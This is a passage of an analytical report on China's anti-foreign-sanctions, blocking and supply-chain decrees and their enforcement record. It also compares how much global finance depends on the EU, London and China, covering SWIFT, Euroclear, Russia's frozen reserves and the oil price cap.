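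The regulations translated in National Law Review's *Regulations on the Implementation of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2025) list three main measures: refusing visas or deporting people, freezing property in China, and banning or restricting dealings between the target and anyone in China. Everyone in China must carry out these measures. Clifford Chance's *China Introduces Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2021) adds that government departments can restrict the activities of anyone who doesn't.

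The State Council issued implementing regulations in March 2025 that filled in many details. They list the kinds of property that departments can freeze, including cash, bank deposits, securities, shares in companies, intellectual property and money that others owe the target. They also divide the work of freezing among the police, customs, financial regulators and others.

The regulations also widened the grounds for listing. Their official Chinese text allows departments to list foreign organisations and individuals that carry out, assist or support acts endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests. Article 15 of the 2021 law already appeared to cover more than foreign restrictions on China, as the law firm Perkins Coie points out. Beijing could therefore freeze the assets of a foreign AI company that it considered dangerous to China, even if no foreign state had sanctioned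 anyone.

These freezes have two limits that help a target:

- The law has no automatic ownership test like the American 50 percent rule, as Fangda Partners' *Key Issues for Multinational Companies in Light of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* explains. If China lists an American company that owns 80 percent of a Singaporean one, the Singaporean company is covered only if the departments announce it. Banks in China have much less research to do than banks in Britain, but a target can shift business to an unlisted affiliate until the departments notice.
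- The freeze covers property within China's territory, which Perkins Coie reads as the mainland. On that reading it would not directly reach an account in Hong Kong.

Departments may suspend, change or cancel the measures if circumstances change, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025), but their decisions are final. Mondaq's *China Enacts Law to Counter Foreign Sanctions* interprets this to mean that a target can seek neither an administrative appeal nor court review.

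The law also contains a blocking rule, Article 12, which forbids any organisation or individual to implement, or help implement, discriminatory foreign restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations. Chinese citizens and organisations harmed by a violation can sue for damages. Unlike the duty under the Commerce Ministry's blocking rules, this one applies without a prohibition order, so companies have to work out for themselves which foreign measures China would consider discriminatory.

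Banks have particular reason to worry about the word "implement". Suppose an American bank freezes a Chinese customer's account because OFAC has listed the customer. Han Kun (2021), a Chinese law firm, thought it unclear whether this could put the bank on the countermeasure list, since a narrow reading of the word would cover only the officials and agencies that run the sanctions. The 2025 regulations offer a milder option. Departments can summon anyone who implements the foreign measure, order a correction and take further action, according to WilmerHale's *China Further Formalizes Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Legal Arsenal* (2025).

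### Decree 834 on supply chains

The State Council published Decree 834 on 7 April 2026, and it took effect at once. Much of it concerns stockpiles, early warnings and emergency plans, but Articles 14 and 15 add new grounds for punishing foreigners. Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026) contains a full translation.

Article 14 covers foreign states, regions and international organisations that discriminate against China in ways that harm its supply chains. In response, China can restrict trade or charge special fees. It can also put the people and organisations involved on the countermeasure list, which allows it to freeze their assets under the 2021 law.

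Article 15 covers foreign companies' own business decisions. It applies when a company violates normal market principles, disrupts its dealings with Chinese partners or discriminates against them, and so causes or threatens substantial harm to China's supply chains. The authorities can restrict the company's trade with China, its investment there and its cooperation with Chinese partners, and can keep its staff out of the country. They can do the same to companies it controls. Article 15 doesn't mention freezing assets, but a ban on cooperation with Chinese partners could cover a bank's business with them.

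The Commerce Ministry conducts the investigations under measures it issued on 24 June 2026. CTILS's *China Continues to Develop its Anti-sanctions Toolkit and Put Them into Action* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, describes how the ministry judges harm. The ministry considers the security of the supply chain, the smooth flow of what passes through it, China's competitiveness, and any other factor it thinks relevant. The lawyers warn that moving production out of China could count as harm to security. A foreign bank that withdrew credit from a Chinese manufacturer for political reasons might also be investigated, because the flow of capital is covered too.

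The ministry can question people, hold hearings and inspect premises, even abroad if the foreign government doesn't object. The company can argue its case, but if it seriously obstructs the investigation, the ministry can decide on the facts it already has. The ministry can drop the case if the foreign state or company withdraws the offending measure, removes the harm or reaches a settlement with the Chinese government. The decree has no article on lifting measures once they are in place.

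Article 13 could make sanctions harder for other countries to enforce. It lets the authorities act against anyone who breaks Chinese rules by collecting information about supply chains in China. A European bank needs much the same information to check whether a Chinese supplier belongs to a Russian on a sanctions list, and local investigators may hesitate to gather it.

### Decree 835 and the malicious entity list

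The second decree, on "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction", followed on 13 April 2026. Extraterritorial jurisdiction means applying a country's law to conduct outside its borders. The decree covers foreign laws, investigations and court orders as well as sanctions. The Japanese export-control association CISTEC (2026) notes that it is dated 7 April, the day Decree 834 appeared. This is probably why law firms sometimes confuse the two decrees.

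It gives the central role to the State Council's "rule-of-law department", which in practice is the Justice Ministry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China's New Countermeasures Regulation*. The firm thinks that EU sanctions packages could well fall within the decree. Suppose, then, that the EU freezes the assets of a Chinese machine-tool maker, and a German bank with a Shanghai subsidiary blocks the company's accounts. Under the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities* (2026), the case could proceed as follows:

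1. The toolmaker asks the Justice Ministry to examine the EU measure. The ministry and other departments consider whether it violates international law, whether the EU has an appropriate connection to the conduct, whether it harms China or Chinese companies, and any other relevant factors.
2. If the ministry finds the measure improper, it can publish its finding. Nobody may carry out the measure or help to do so.
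3. Departments can inspect the bank's premises, copy its papers, summon its managers and order it to change course. The ministry can also issue a prohibition order against carrying out the measure.
4. If the bank breaks that order, it can be fined, shut out of government contracts, or restricted in its trade and its transfers of data. The toolmaker can sue it for damages.
5. Departments can also put the German bank on the malicious entity list, which the decree created.

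The malicious entity list is for foreigners who "promote or participate in" implementing an improper measure. (Geopolitechs translates its name as "List of Unreliable Entities", but that is the name of an older Commerce Ministry list.) Departments can freeze a listed party's property in China, forbid Chinese people and organisations to do business with it or give it data, restrict its trade and investment, fine it, and bar or deport its staff. They can apply the same measures to organisations that the listed party controls or helps to run.

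It is uncertain whether the German bank could be put on the list. The decree uses one phrase for those who promote or participate in a foreign measure and another for those who carry it out or assist. Han Kun's Chinese-language memo on foreign banks treats these as separate groups. A bank that lobbied for the sanctions would clearly belong to the first group, while one that only obeyed its own regulator may belong to the second. Those in the second group still face orders and lawsuits, but perhaps cannot be listed.

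The exemption procedure would not help the German parent much. Everyone, inside or outside China, has a duty not to carry out the EU measure, but only Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for permission to carry it out. The Shanghai subsidiary could probably apply to the Justice Ministry, stating the facts, its reasons and the scope of the exemption it needs, and the ministries would decide together. The decree sets no deadline for an answer, whereas the Commerce Ministry has 30 days under its own blocking rules.

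A listed party can apply to have the measures suspended, changed or cancelled if it can show, for example, that it has corrected its conduct and undone the consequences. The German bank might have to break EU law to do this, by releasing the toolmaker's money. Chinese companies that need to deal with a listed party can ask for permission, as they can under the unreliable entity list.

Decree 835 leaves the Commerce Ministry's rules in place. Under Article 19, existing provisions continue to apply when a foreign state improperly restricts Chinese business with third countries. If the EU had frozen the toolmaker's assets over its sales to Russia, the Commerce Ministry might therefore handle the case. The Justice Ministry's first two findings, in May and August 2026, both concerned EU foreign-subsidy investigations, which do not involve third countries.

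Since 15 September 2026, a further decree, No. 841, has given immigration officers an explicit basis for refusing entry to foreigners on any of the three lists, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026).

### Which of these laws reach money

Only two of the five instruments allow departments to freeze a foreigner's assets in their own right.

| Instrument | Asset freeze | Ban on dealing with the target | Forbids obeying foreign measures |
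|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable entity list (2020) | Not named | Trade and investment | No |
| Blocking rules (2021) | No | No | Yes, once the Commerce Ministry issues an order |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) and regulations (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes, without an order |
| Decree 834 (2026) | Only through the countermeasure list | Yes | No, but it can punish a company for cutting off Chinese partners |
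| Decree 835 (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a Justice Ministry finding |

Within its own territory, China therefore has the legal power to do most of what the EU and Britain can do to a target's money. A ban on dealings also binds Chinese banks, so it could force them to close a foreign company's yuan accounts even if the company had no assets worth freezing.

The penalties for disobedience are harder to compare because the unreliable entity list, the blocking rules and Decree 835 all allow fines but set no maximum. A bank in Shanghai therefore cannot calculate its largest possible fine from these texts, as a British bank can for a fine from OFSI.

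### Defensive or coercive?

Chinese officials describe these laws as self-defence. Zhang Yesui, a spokesman for the legislature, called the 2021 law a "defensive measure" that was essentially different from other countries' unilateral sanctions, according to Jiemian's *China's anti-foreign sanctions law*. A commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu attributed the April decrees to an American threat of secondary sanctions against Chinese banks that held Iranian money. It argued that Chinese companies with lawful contracts in Iran needed some protection from other countries' disputes.

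Foreign lawyers complain mostly about vagueness. Steptoe's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* found that the 2021 law's broad definitions leave the government considerable discretion. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* makes the same criticism of Decree 835, especially its clause on "other factors". Geopolitechs describes a move from passive defence to a partly offensive posture, because Decree 835 asserts China's own right to regulate conduct abroad.

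The blocking rules fit Beijing's description of its laws as defensive. They apply only when a foreign law interferes with Chinese business in third countries, much like the EU's blocking rule. Article 3 of the 2021 law also responds to other states' actions, although punishing an official's spouse is an unusual form of defence.

The other triggers are much broader. Under the unreliable entity list and the 2025 regulations, China can act against a company for endangering its "development interests", even when there is no foreign sanction to counter. Under Decree 834, it can punish a private company for a business decision. China Daily's *Industrial, supply chain rule enacted* (2026) cites analysts who call that decree a well-calibrated response and deny that it is about decoupling. But the decree covers harm that a company only threatens to cause, and it might apply to a company that moves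 a factory to Vietnam to spread its risks, even though it encourages enterprises to diversify their own suppliers.

When the unreliable entity list appeared, China's Ministry of Commerce promised that law-abiding foreign companies had no need to worry. The promise is of little use to a company whose own government orders it to stop supplying a Chinese customer, because obeying that order may give China grounds to put the company on the list.

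Decree 835 contains some restraints. It requires an assessment before a finding, offers exemptions, and suggests treaties or consultations when two states claim authority over the same conduct. But it condemns foreign measures that lack an "appropriate" connection to the foreign state and claims jurisdiction for China over any conduct with an "appropriate" connection to China, without defining the word in either place. Foreign jurisdiction now has to be "justified" as well as lawful, as the legal scholar Zheng Sophia Tang points out in *From Legality to Justification*, and China's ministries decide whether it is justified.

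European sanctions law also has vague terms, such as "dominant influence" over a company. A company on the EU's list can ask the General Court to decide what those terms mean, whereas one on China's countermeasure list can only ask the government to reconsider its decision.

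## How has China used these laws?

At first China barely used these laws. In March 2024, more than three years after China issued the rules for its unreliable entity list, OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned people and companies, recorded only two companies on it. By 7 August 2026, according to *China's Counter-Sanctions Measures* (Li, 2026), China had put 81 entities on that list and 89 entities, 78 individuals and the senior managers of nine entities on its countermeasure list. The counts for both lists include targets whose measures China later suspended or ended.

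The export control list, which names foreigners to whom nobody may supply Chinese dual-use items, has grown faster. The consultancy Sinolytics counted 136 active entries on this list and a related watch list in June 2026, up from 39 in January. Eighty of the 136 were Japanese.

The law firm Fangda Partners puts the total on all of China's blacklists at more than 200 foreign entities. Li's figures for the first two lists add up to 170, and including every entry that Sinolytics counted would bring the total to about 300. Counts also differ because some include branches. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) counts 22 entities in a round of October 2025 for which the Chinese government gave 14. These are some of the main rounds:

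| Date | List | Whom China listed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Unreliable entity | 2 American arms makers |
| February 2025 | Unreliable entity | An American clothing group and an American maker of gene sequencers |
| April 2025 | Unreliable entity | 17 American defence firms |
| August 2025 | Countermeasure | 2 Lithuanian banks |
| October 2025 | Unreliable entity | 14 foreign entities, including the chip analysts TechInsights |
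| April 2026 | Export control | 7 European entities, mostly in arms and aerospace |
| June 2026 | Export control | 10 American entities, including drone makers |
| July 2026 | Export control | 14 EU entities |
| August 2026 | Countermeasure | 7 American entities |

Probably only a small minority of the listed companies had business in China to lose, though none of these sources gives a number. Chambers names aviation, aerospace, arms, artificial intelligence and drones as the fields most affected. The United States has banned arms sales to China since 1989, so an American missile maker loses little when China refuses to trade with it.

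### Four companies on the unreliable entity list

In February 2023 China put the first two companies on the list, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon Missiles & Defense, for selling arms to Taiwan. It banned them from trading with China or making new investments there, barred their senior managers from the country, and fined each company twice the value of its arms contracts with Taiwan since the list took effect. Neither is known to have paid, and both continued to supply Taiwan. China listed Raytheon's missile business but not its parent, which also owns Pratt & Whitney, a maker of engines for Chinese airliners. This spared the part of the group that had business to lose in China, as well as China's own airlines.

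Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, had much more at stake. China listed it in February 2025, together with PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein, just as new American tariffs took effect. The Commerce Ministry accused both of cutting off or discriminating against Chinese companies. A month later it banned Illumina from exporting sequencers to China, where the company had made about 7 percent of its sales. Illumina lowered its profit forecast and announced about $100 million in savings. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce with Washington, China agreed to suspend or remove the measures it had taken against American companies since early March.

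TechInsights is a Canadian company that takes chips apart to find out who made them and how. In October 2025 China put it and others on its unreliable entity list. The Ministry of Commerce accused them of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China, and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. People and organisations in China may not do business with the listed entities and, in particular, may not send them data, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025). A ban on information could harm a research company more than a ban on trade, but TechInsights can still buy Chinese phones abroad and take them apart. There is no public figure for what the listing has cost the company.

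China has often suspended measures soon after imposing them. It began to suspend those against the 17 defence firms within weeks and later ended some permanently, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). In November 2026 it extended the suspension for 11 of these firms. Steptoe (2026) suggested that China's measures of August 2026 might likewise serve as both retaliation and bargaining leverage. Measures that do the target little harm are still useful as leverage, because Beijing gives up little by offering to lift them.

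### The order to ignore American sanctions

On 2 May 2026 the Commerce Ministry issued its first order under the 2021 blocking rules. The order forbids people to recognise, enforce or comply with the American sanctions on five private Chinese refiners. OFAC had put the five on its sanctions list between March 2025 and April 2026 for allegedly buying Iranian oil. The best known is Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian, one of the largest private refineries in China. According to Reed Smith, the ministry also based the order on the National Security Law, the Foreign Relations Law and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

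Lawyers disagree about how far the order extends. Squire Patton Boggs argues in *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* that it binds Chinese citizens and companies registered in China, so it covers an American bank's Shanghai subsidiary but not an American who manages it. A lawyer at Global Law Office argues in CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026) that the authorities could restrict a disobedient foreign company's trade and its access to data, because the ministry also relied on the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

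He also notes that ending a contract does not normally break the order if the sanctions make the deal impossible in practice. A Chinese bank could therefore probably refuse to send Hengli's dollars through New York, where an American bank would freeze them. It would find it harder to justify refusing a yuan payment inside China.

On 6 May the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, responded that anyone who complied with the Chinese order, including foreign banks, risked secondary sanctions. The US Treasury had also sent warning letters to two Chinese banks about transactions tied to Iran.

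### What the banks did

Shortly before the order appeared, however, China's banking regulator orally told the largest banks to pause new yuan loans to the five refiners and review their dealings with them, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*. It told the banks not to call in existing loans. A long pause could have hurt Hengli badly, because its listed parent had said in April that it and its units planned to secure 235 billion yuan ($34.4 billion) of bank credit this year, according to Fortune (2026).

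The two instructions make sense together if Beijing wanted to defy the United States in public without risking its biggest banks' access to dollars. Bloomberg notes that these banks have complied with American sanctions before, even those on senior Hong Kong officials. Beijing used to send payments for Iranian business through Bank of Kunlun, a smaller bank that is under American sanctions.

Hengli lost business despite the order. Howe and Chen (2026) reported that its Singapore trading arm, which employed about 100 people, was about to close. The Chinese company Wanhua Chemical had suspended a long-term agreement to buy benzene from it. Traders thought Hengli might also lose a planned investment by the oil company Saudi Aramco. But the refinery could run largely as usual because it sells mostly within China, has Beijing's support and, by its own account, buys its oil in yuan.

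Foreign banks had little reason to change their behaviour. Stephenson Harwood says international banks and insurers often cut ties with refiners on the American sanctions list. *China's blocking order leaves shipping, oil and banking compliance teams navigating*, published by Lloyd's List, found that most companies in the market still feared American sanctions far more than the Chinese order.

The United States has also avoided a direct confrontation. After a visit to Beijing in May, President Trump said he was considering lifting the sanctions on the refiners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). In August the Treasury sanctioned more than 60 other targets over Iran but again spared the major Chinese banks, The National (2026) reported. Neither government has yet forced a big Chinese bank to choose openly between the two countries'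 rules.

### Suing those who obey foreign sanctions

Chinese companies have had more success in court, at least when the other side had something valuable in China. In 2024 a Swiss equipment company withheld a final payment of $11.86 million from a Chinese marine engineering company because of American sanctions. Chambers tells what followed:

1. In September 2024 the Nanjing Maritime Court let the Chinese company seize the ship involved.
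2. In October the company sued under Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, claiming 86 million yuan.
3. The Swiss company applied to the sanctioning state for permission to pay, and gave the court a guarantee of 99.7 million yuan to get the ship released.
4. The court explained the legal consequences of helping to enforce foreign sanctions, and the two sides reached a settlement within 39 days.

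The seized ship probably mattered more than the new law, since any creditor with a claim that large would want to hold a ship. The Swiss company tried to satisfy both governments by requesting permission, and the court did not have to make it defy the United States.

The Supreme People's Court cited another victory in its work report of March 2026. A foreign company had refused to sign a bill of lading, the document that entitles its holder to collect a cargo, because the Chinese company that needed it was under sanctions. A Chinese court issued an injunction ordering the foreign company to hand over the document and pay compensation. In shipping, a quick injunction can be worth more than damages, because the goods may spoil or the buyer may back out while the case goes on.

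Two pending cases will show more about how these laws apply to banks. In July 2023 Haiyue Energy, a Chinese state-controlled company, sent about $40 million to a Hong Kong oil trader through two American correspondent banks. The payments never arrived. OFAC sanctioned the trader seven months later, and in May 2024 the banks told Haiyue that they had frozen the money or "released" it to OFAC. Haiyue itself was not under sanctions. In February and March 2026 it sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai for the full sum plus interest, according to Morrison Foerster.

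If Haiyue wins, an American bank could have to pay in China for obeying American law at home. Banks might then keep less money in their Chinese subsidiaries or turn away Chinese customers who trade in oil. Either reaction would protect the banks without helping Chinese companies much.

Wingtech, a Chinese semiconductor company, brought a much larger claim in May 2026. It is seeking about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) from Nexperia, its Dutch subsidiary, and Nexperia's executives because they carried out Dutch measures that took control of Nexperia away from Wingtech. The Chinese government had already intervened in the dispute with an export ban.

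### Rare earths and other exports

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia that might move production out of Europe. Four days later China banned Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain components, and European carmakers began to worry about their supplies. In November the Dutch minister suspended the order, citing progress in talks with China. China did not get everything it wanted, because a Dutch court had separately placed nearly all the voting rights of Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner, under an administrator.

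China's controls on rare earths put pressure on many more countries. Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 China began requiring an export licence for seven of them. In October it announced controls on five more, and on products made abroad with Chinese rare earths.

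The October controls followed an American rule that extended export restrictions to any company at least half-owned by companies on a US trade blacklist. The rule covered an estimated 20,000 more companies in China alone, according to Koren's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, Washington suspended the rule and China suspended its October controls, each for a year. The truce also covered tariffs, so it is impossible to say how much of the American concession was due to the rare earth controls. No American concession of this size has followed any of China's asset freezes or bans on arms makers.

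China has extended its suspensions of export controls by only two months at a time, which maintains the threat of reimposing them. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the October controls are suspended until 10 January 2027. A 2024 ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China still bans sales of dual-use items to the American military, and its April 2025 licensing rules still let it delay or refuse shipments of the metals they cover.

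This evidence suggests that trade is China's stronger weapon. Carmakers cannot quickly replace Chinese magnets, but most of the foreigners on China's lists can manage without a Chinese bank account. The best example of financial pressure working is a small one, in which China hit two Lithuanian banks, the EU then dropped its sanctions on two Chinese banks, and China lifted its own measures in return.

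Trade controls also have a serious weakness: they give customers a reason to find other suppliers. In April 2026 the United States and the EU signed a memorandum on critical minerals that aims to reduce their dependence on China, according to CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026). New mines and refineries take years to build, so the threat to restrict rare earths should remain effective for some time, but probably for less time if China uses it more often.

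### Quick decisions, few known punishments

China can decide very quickly. It put the seven European entities on its export control list on 24 April 2026, the day after the EU's 20th package targeted Chinese companies. (Squire Patton Boggs calls this an unreliable entity listing, but the announcement, as summarised by CTILS, bans exports of dual-use items.) The ministry said it listed the seven because they had sold arms to Taiwan or colluded with it. On 24 July, according to Li, China listed 14 EU entities in response to the EU's 21st package, which had targeted 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong.

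Finding out whether anyone in China breaks these measures is much harder. Chinese sanctions law contains no explicit general duty to report violations, according to Chambers, although companies must report foreign restrictions under the blocking rules and citizens must report threats to national security. The authorities can also act on tips. China does not publish its targets as structured data that screening software can read, according to OpenSanctions, so banks have to work from scattered announcements, and a small bank could easily miss a name.

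Chambers lists many possible penalties for people in China who ignore countermeasures, from fines to criminal prosecution, but gives no example of anyone who was penalized. Its only example of criminal enforcement is unrelated to the lists of foreign companies: Ren Fang received 14 months in prison and a fine of 2,000 yuan for promoting terrorism. Li's August 2026 overview doesn't mention a penalty for breaking the blocking order, even though Wanhua had suspended its purchases from Hengli.

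Some cases may be unpublished. The authorities may also have little need for formal punishment, because the state owns the largest banks and a regulator can direct them by phone. The pause in lending to the refiners shows that Beijing is well placed to do this. It could cut off a foreign company the same way, without investigators or published penalty notices like OFSI's. Spoken instructions work less well on thousands of private traders and small banks, which may never receive them and have seen nobody fined for ignoring the lists.

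## How much of world finance runs through Europe, London and China?

China can shut a foreign company out of Chinese banks with a few phone calls, but few foreign companies need those banks much. Many more need euros, sterling or a bank in London. The table compares the dollar, the euro, sterling and the Chinese renminbi, which is counted in yuan, on the four usual measures of how widely people use a currency.

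| Share of | Dollar | Euro | Sterling | Renminbi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official reserves, second quarter of 2026 | 56.7% | 20.6% | 4.57% | 2.11% |
| Currency trading, April 2025 (shares add up to 200%) | 89% | 29% | 10% | 8.5% |
| Payments over SWIFT, October 2026 | 51.3% | 20.82% | 7.02% | 2.95% |
| Trade finance over SWIFT, May 2026 | 82.5% | 5.51% | Under 0.18% | 7% |

Official reserves are the foreign money and bonds that central banks hold. They total $13.22 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). Applying the IMF shares reported in ПРАЙМ's *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до 20,6%* (2026) to that total gives about $2.7 trillion in euros but only about $280 billion in renminbi. The IMF leaves out gold, which a central bank can keep in its own vault, beyond the reach of foreign governments.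 It also leaves out the foreign assets of other state institutions. China's state banks have almost as many foreign assets as its central bank, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026).

The trading figures come from a survey that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, runs every three years. BIS (2025) counted $9.6 trillion of currency trades a day in April 2025, with the dollar on one side of 89 percent of them. The currencies' shares add up to 200 percent because every trade involves two currencies. These figures are preliminary, and the BIS has since finalised them. The survey covers a single month and measures how much traders buy and sell a currency, which is a poor guide to how badly an ordinary company needs it.

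The payment figures measure the value of the instructions that banks send over SWIFT, including transfers between the banks themselves. In October 2026 the euro's share was the lowest on record, according to РИА Новости's *Доля евро в расчетах через SWIFT достигла исторического минимума* (2026), a few months after its share of reserves had reached its highest level since 2014. The European Central Bank's *The international role of the euro, June 2026* (2026), which combines many such indicators into one index, found that the euro's international role grew moderately during 2025. SWIFT shares can move just because banks change how they send messages, according to Swift's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026), so one low month is weak evidence that the euro is being used less. The euro's share also includes payments inside the euro area. Excluding them lowers it from 22.35 to 13.92 percent in the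 May data.

SWIFT's figures probably understate the renminbi's share of global payments. *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* (Ding, 2026) reports that China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, put the share at 6 to 7 percent after including China's own payment system and banks' internal transfers. Some payments in other currencies also bypass SWIFT, so the comparison is fair only if Pan's estimate counts them too. Even 7 percent would be about a third of the euro's share.

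Trade finance here means letters of credit and similar services. Under a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the exporter once the shipping papers arrive. The renminbi is used more than the euro in trade finance, but the dollar is used far more than either. The figures leave out sales in which the exporter sends an invoice and waits for payment, which is how companies conduct most trade.

### SWIFT, Euroclear and the euro's own payment system

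The EU's financial reach also rests on three institutions.

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks, but not the money itself. It belongs to the banks and other firms that use it, and connects more than 11,500 institutions in over 200 countries and territories. Because it is a cooperative under Belgian law, it must comply when an EU regulation forbids it to serve a named bank. The EU used this power to cut off Iranian banks in 2012 and Russian banks in 2022 (Voronoi, *Charted*, 2026).

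A bank disconnected from SWIFT still has its accounts, and it can send instructions by another network or ask a connected bank to pay on its behalf. These methods are slower and riskier, and many foreign banks will refuse to take part. Disconnection also affects everyone who needs to pay the bank. In March 2022 the EU left Sberbank and Gazprombank connected because Europeans were paying for Russian energy through them. It did not disconnect Sberbank until that June.

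Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, records who holds which bonds and shares, and moves them from seller to buyer when the buyer pays. Its customers are mostly banks and central banks, and it holds securities worth more than €40 trillion. If a foreign central bank owns German government bonds, its ownership may consist of an entry in Euroclear's books. An order that forbids Euroclear to change that entry stops the central bank from selling the bonds, and when they mature, the cash stays in Brussels.

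The third institution is T2, the system that the European Central Bank and the euro area's national central banks use to settle large euro payments. Banks pay each other by moving balances between their accounts at these central banks. A bank in Brazil or Malaysia normally has no such account, so it needs a branch or a correspondent bank in Europe. The EU therefore has much the same control over euro payments as the United States has over dollar payments, but foreigners need euros less often.

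### Russia's frozen reserves

The largest use of this power was against Russia's central bank. On 28 February 2022, four days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned transactions involving the bank's reserves. The United States, Britain, Japan and others did much the same. Together they blocked about $300 billion (bne IntelliNews, *Yuan's share in global trade finance quadruples to 8% as de-dollarisation continues*). This was nearly half of Russia's reserves, and more than the world's central banks now hold in renminbi.

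About €210 billion of Russia's frozen reserves was in the EU in late 2025. Euroclear held about €185 billion of this, and French banks held much of the other €25 billion. Russia had put so much there partly because its central bank had cut its dollar holdings after earlier US sanctions. By the start of 2022, it held about a third of its reserves in euros and only about a tenth in dollars. Western governments could not freeze its renminbi or the gold it kept in Russia.

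Russia still owns the reserves, but it cannot use them. As its bonds matured, cash piled up at Euroclear, which invested it and earned interest. In 2024 the EU began to take most of these profits for Ukraine. The G7 countries also agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion, to be repaid from the profits.

Until December 2025, all EU member states had to agree every six months to renew the freeze, as with the EU's other economic sanctions on Russia. One veto could have released the whole sum, and Hungary had often threatened to use its own. The risk grew when the Commission proposed lending the frozen cash itself to Ukraine, because Euroclear would have been in serious trouble if Russia had suddenly been able to demand the money back.

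On 12 December 2025 the Council therefore adopted a separate regulation that prohibits any transfer of the reserves back to Russia. It based the regulation on Article 122, the economic emergency clause, which lets a qualified majority of governments take measures "appropriate to the economic situation". It argued that returning the money would help Russia continue the war and so do serious economic damage to the EU. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the regulation but could not block it.

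Hungary objected that this was foreign policy disguised as economic policy. The objection has some force, because the EU had frozen the reserves as a sanction and they had mattered to Europe's economy before December 2025. But the economic argument isn't just a pretext, given how large the sum is and how costly the war has been for Europe.

The EU did not go as far as the Commission wanted. Belgium feared that it would have to pay if Russia won a claim against Euroclear, and demanded guarantees that other governments would not give. At a summit on 18 and 19 December, the leaders instead decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the markets, and reserved the right to use the Russian money to repay the loan.

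The freeze no longer needs to be renewed, so a government that wants to release the money has to win a vote to lift it. This makes the freeze much more durable than an ordinary EU sanction. But if the EU had argued over the first ban for two months, as it did over its 20th sanctions package, Russia could have moved a good part of the €210 billion before it was frozen.

### What London adds to sterling

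Sterling is a fairly small currency, but much of what happens in London involves other countries' money. The Bank of England (2025) counted $4.745 trillion a day of currency trading in Britain in April 2025. Britain's share of world trading is 38 percent, twice that of the United States, according to The Asset. Dividing the Bank of England's figure by the world total of $9.6 trillion would overstate that share, because a trade between banks in London and New York is counted in both countries' figures but only once in the world total.

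London even dominates some trading in renminbi. Britain accounted for 38 percent of the renminbi spot trades, meaning trades for prompt delivery, that banks confirmed over SWIFT in May 2026, and China for less than 8 percent. (China's domestic market mostly doesn't use SWIFT for this.)

A bank that trades currencies in London must obey British sanctions there, whatever currency it is trading. Britain can therefore stop its dealers from selling dollars to a Russian on its sanctions list. But the dollars change hands between accounts in the United States, and the customer can look for a dealer in New York or Singapore. The business can evidently move, since Singapore's share of world currency trading rose from 9 to almost 12 percent between 2022 and 2025.

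Foreign banks' London branches bring foreign money under British law more dependably. Many of the world's large banks have a branch in London, and some route payments through it for customers with no other link to Britain. The Citibank case shows that this can put those payments under British law, sometimes without the staff noticing. It also shows that Britain's reach is limited, because a bank can reroute payments once it knows that going through London is the problem.

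Clearing houses would be harder to replace. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a financial contract and pays one side if the other goes bankrupt, which is a different business from clearing payments. The most important in London, LCH, handles most of the world's centrally cleared interest-rate swaps, contracts that banks use to protect themselves against changes in interest rates. Traders prefer to use the same clearing house as everyone else because their gains and losses then partly cancel out, so they need to put up less money as security. The EU has wanted to move its own banks' euro business out of London since Brexit, but has had to let them keep using British clearing houses until June 2028.

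Britain could order LCH to stop serving a listed bank. This would hurt a large international bank, which would have to hedge its risks elsewhere at greater cost. Losing access to LCH would matter much less to a manufacturer or a technology company, which needs a bank account far more than interest-rate swaps.

### The oil price cap

London's other speciality is marine insurance. A dozen mutual insurers, known as P&I clubs, together insure about nine-tenths of the world's ocean-going tonnage against liability for oil spills, collisions and injured crew. Several are in London, where the clubs also share their largest claims and buy much of their own insurance. Ports and canals often turn away tankers that have no proof of cover.

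In December 2022 the G7, the EU and Australia tried to use this position to control the price of Russian oil. They wanted to cut Russia's income without removing its oil from the market, which would have raised prices for everyone. The scheme worked as follows:

1. Governments set a maximum price for Russian crude oil sent by sea, at first $60 a barrel.
2. They forbade their own insurers, shipowners, banks and brokers to serve any cargo sold for more.
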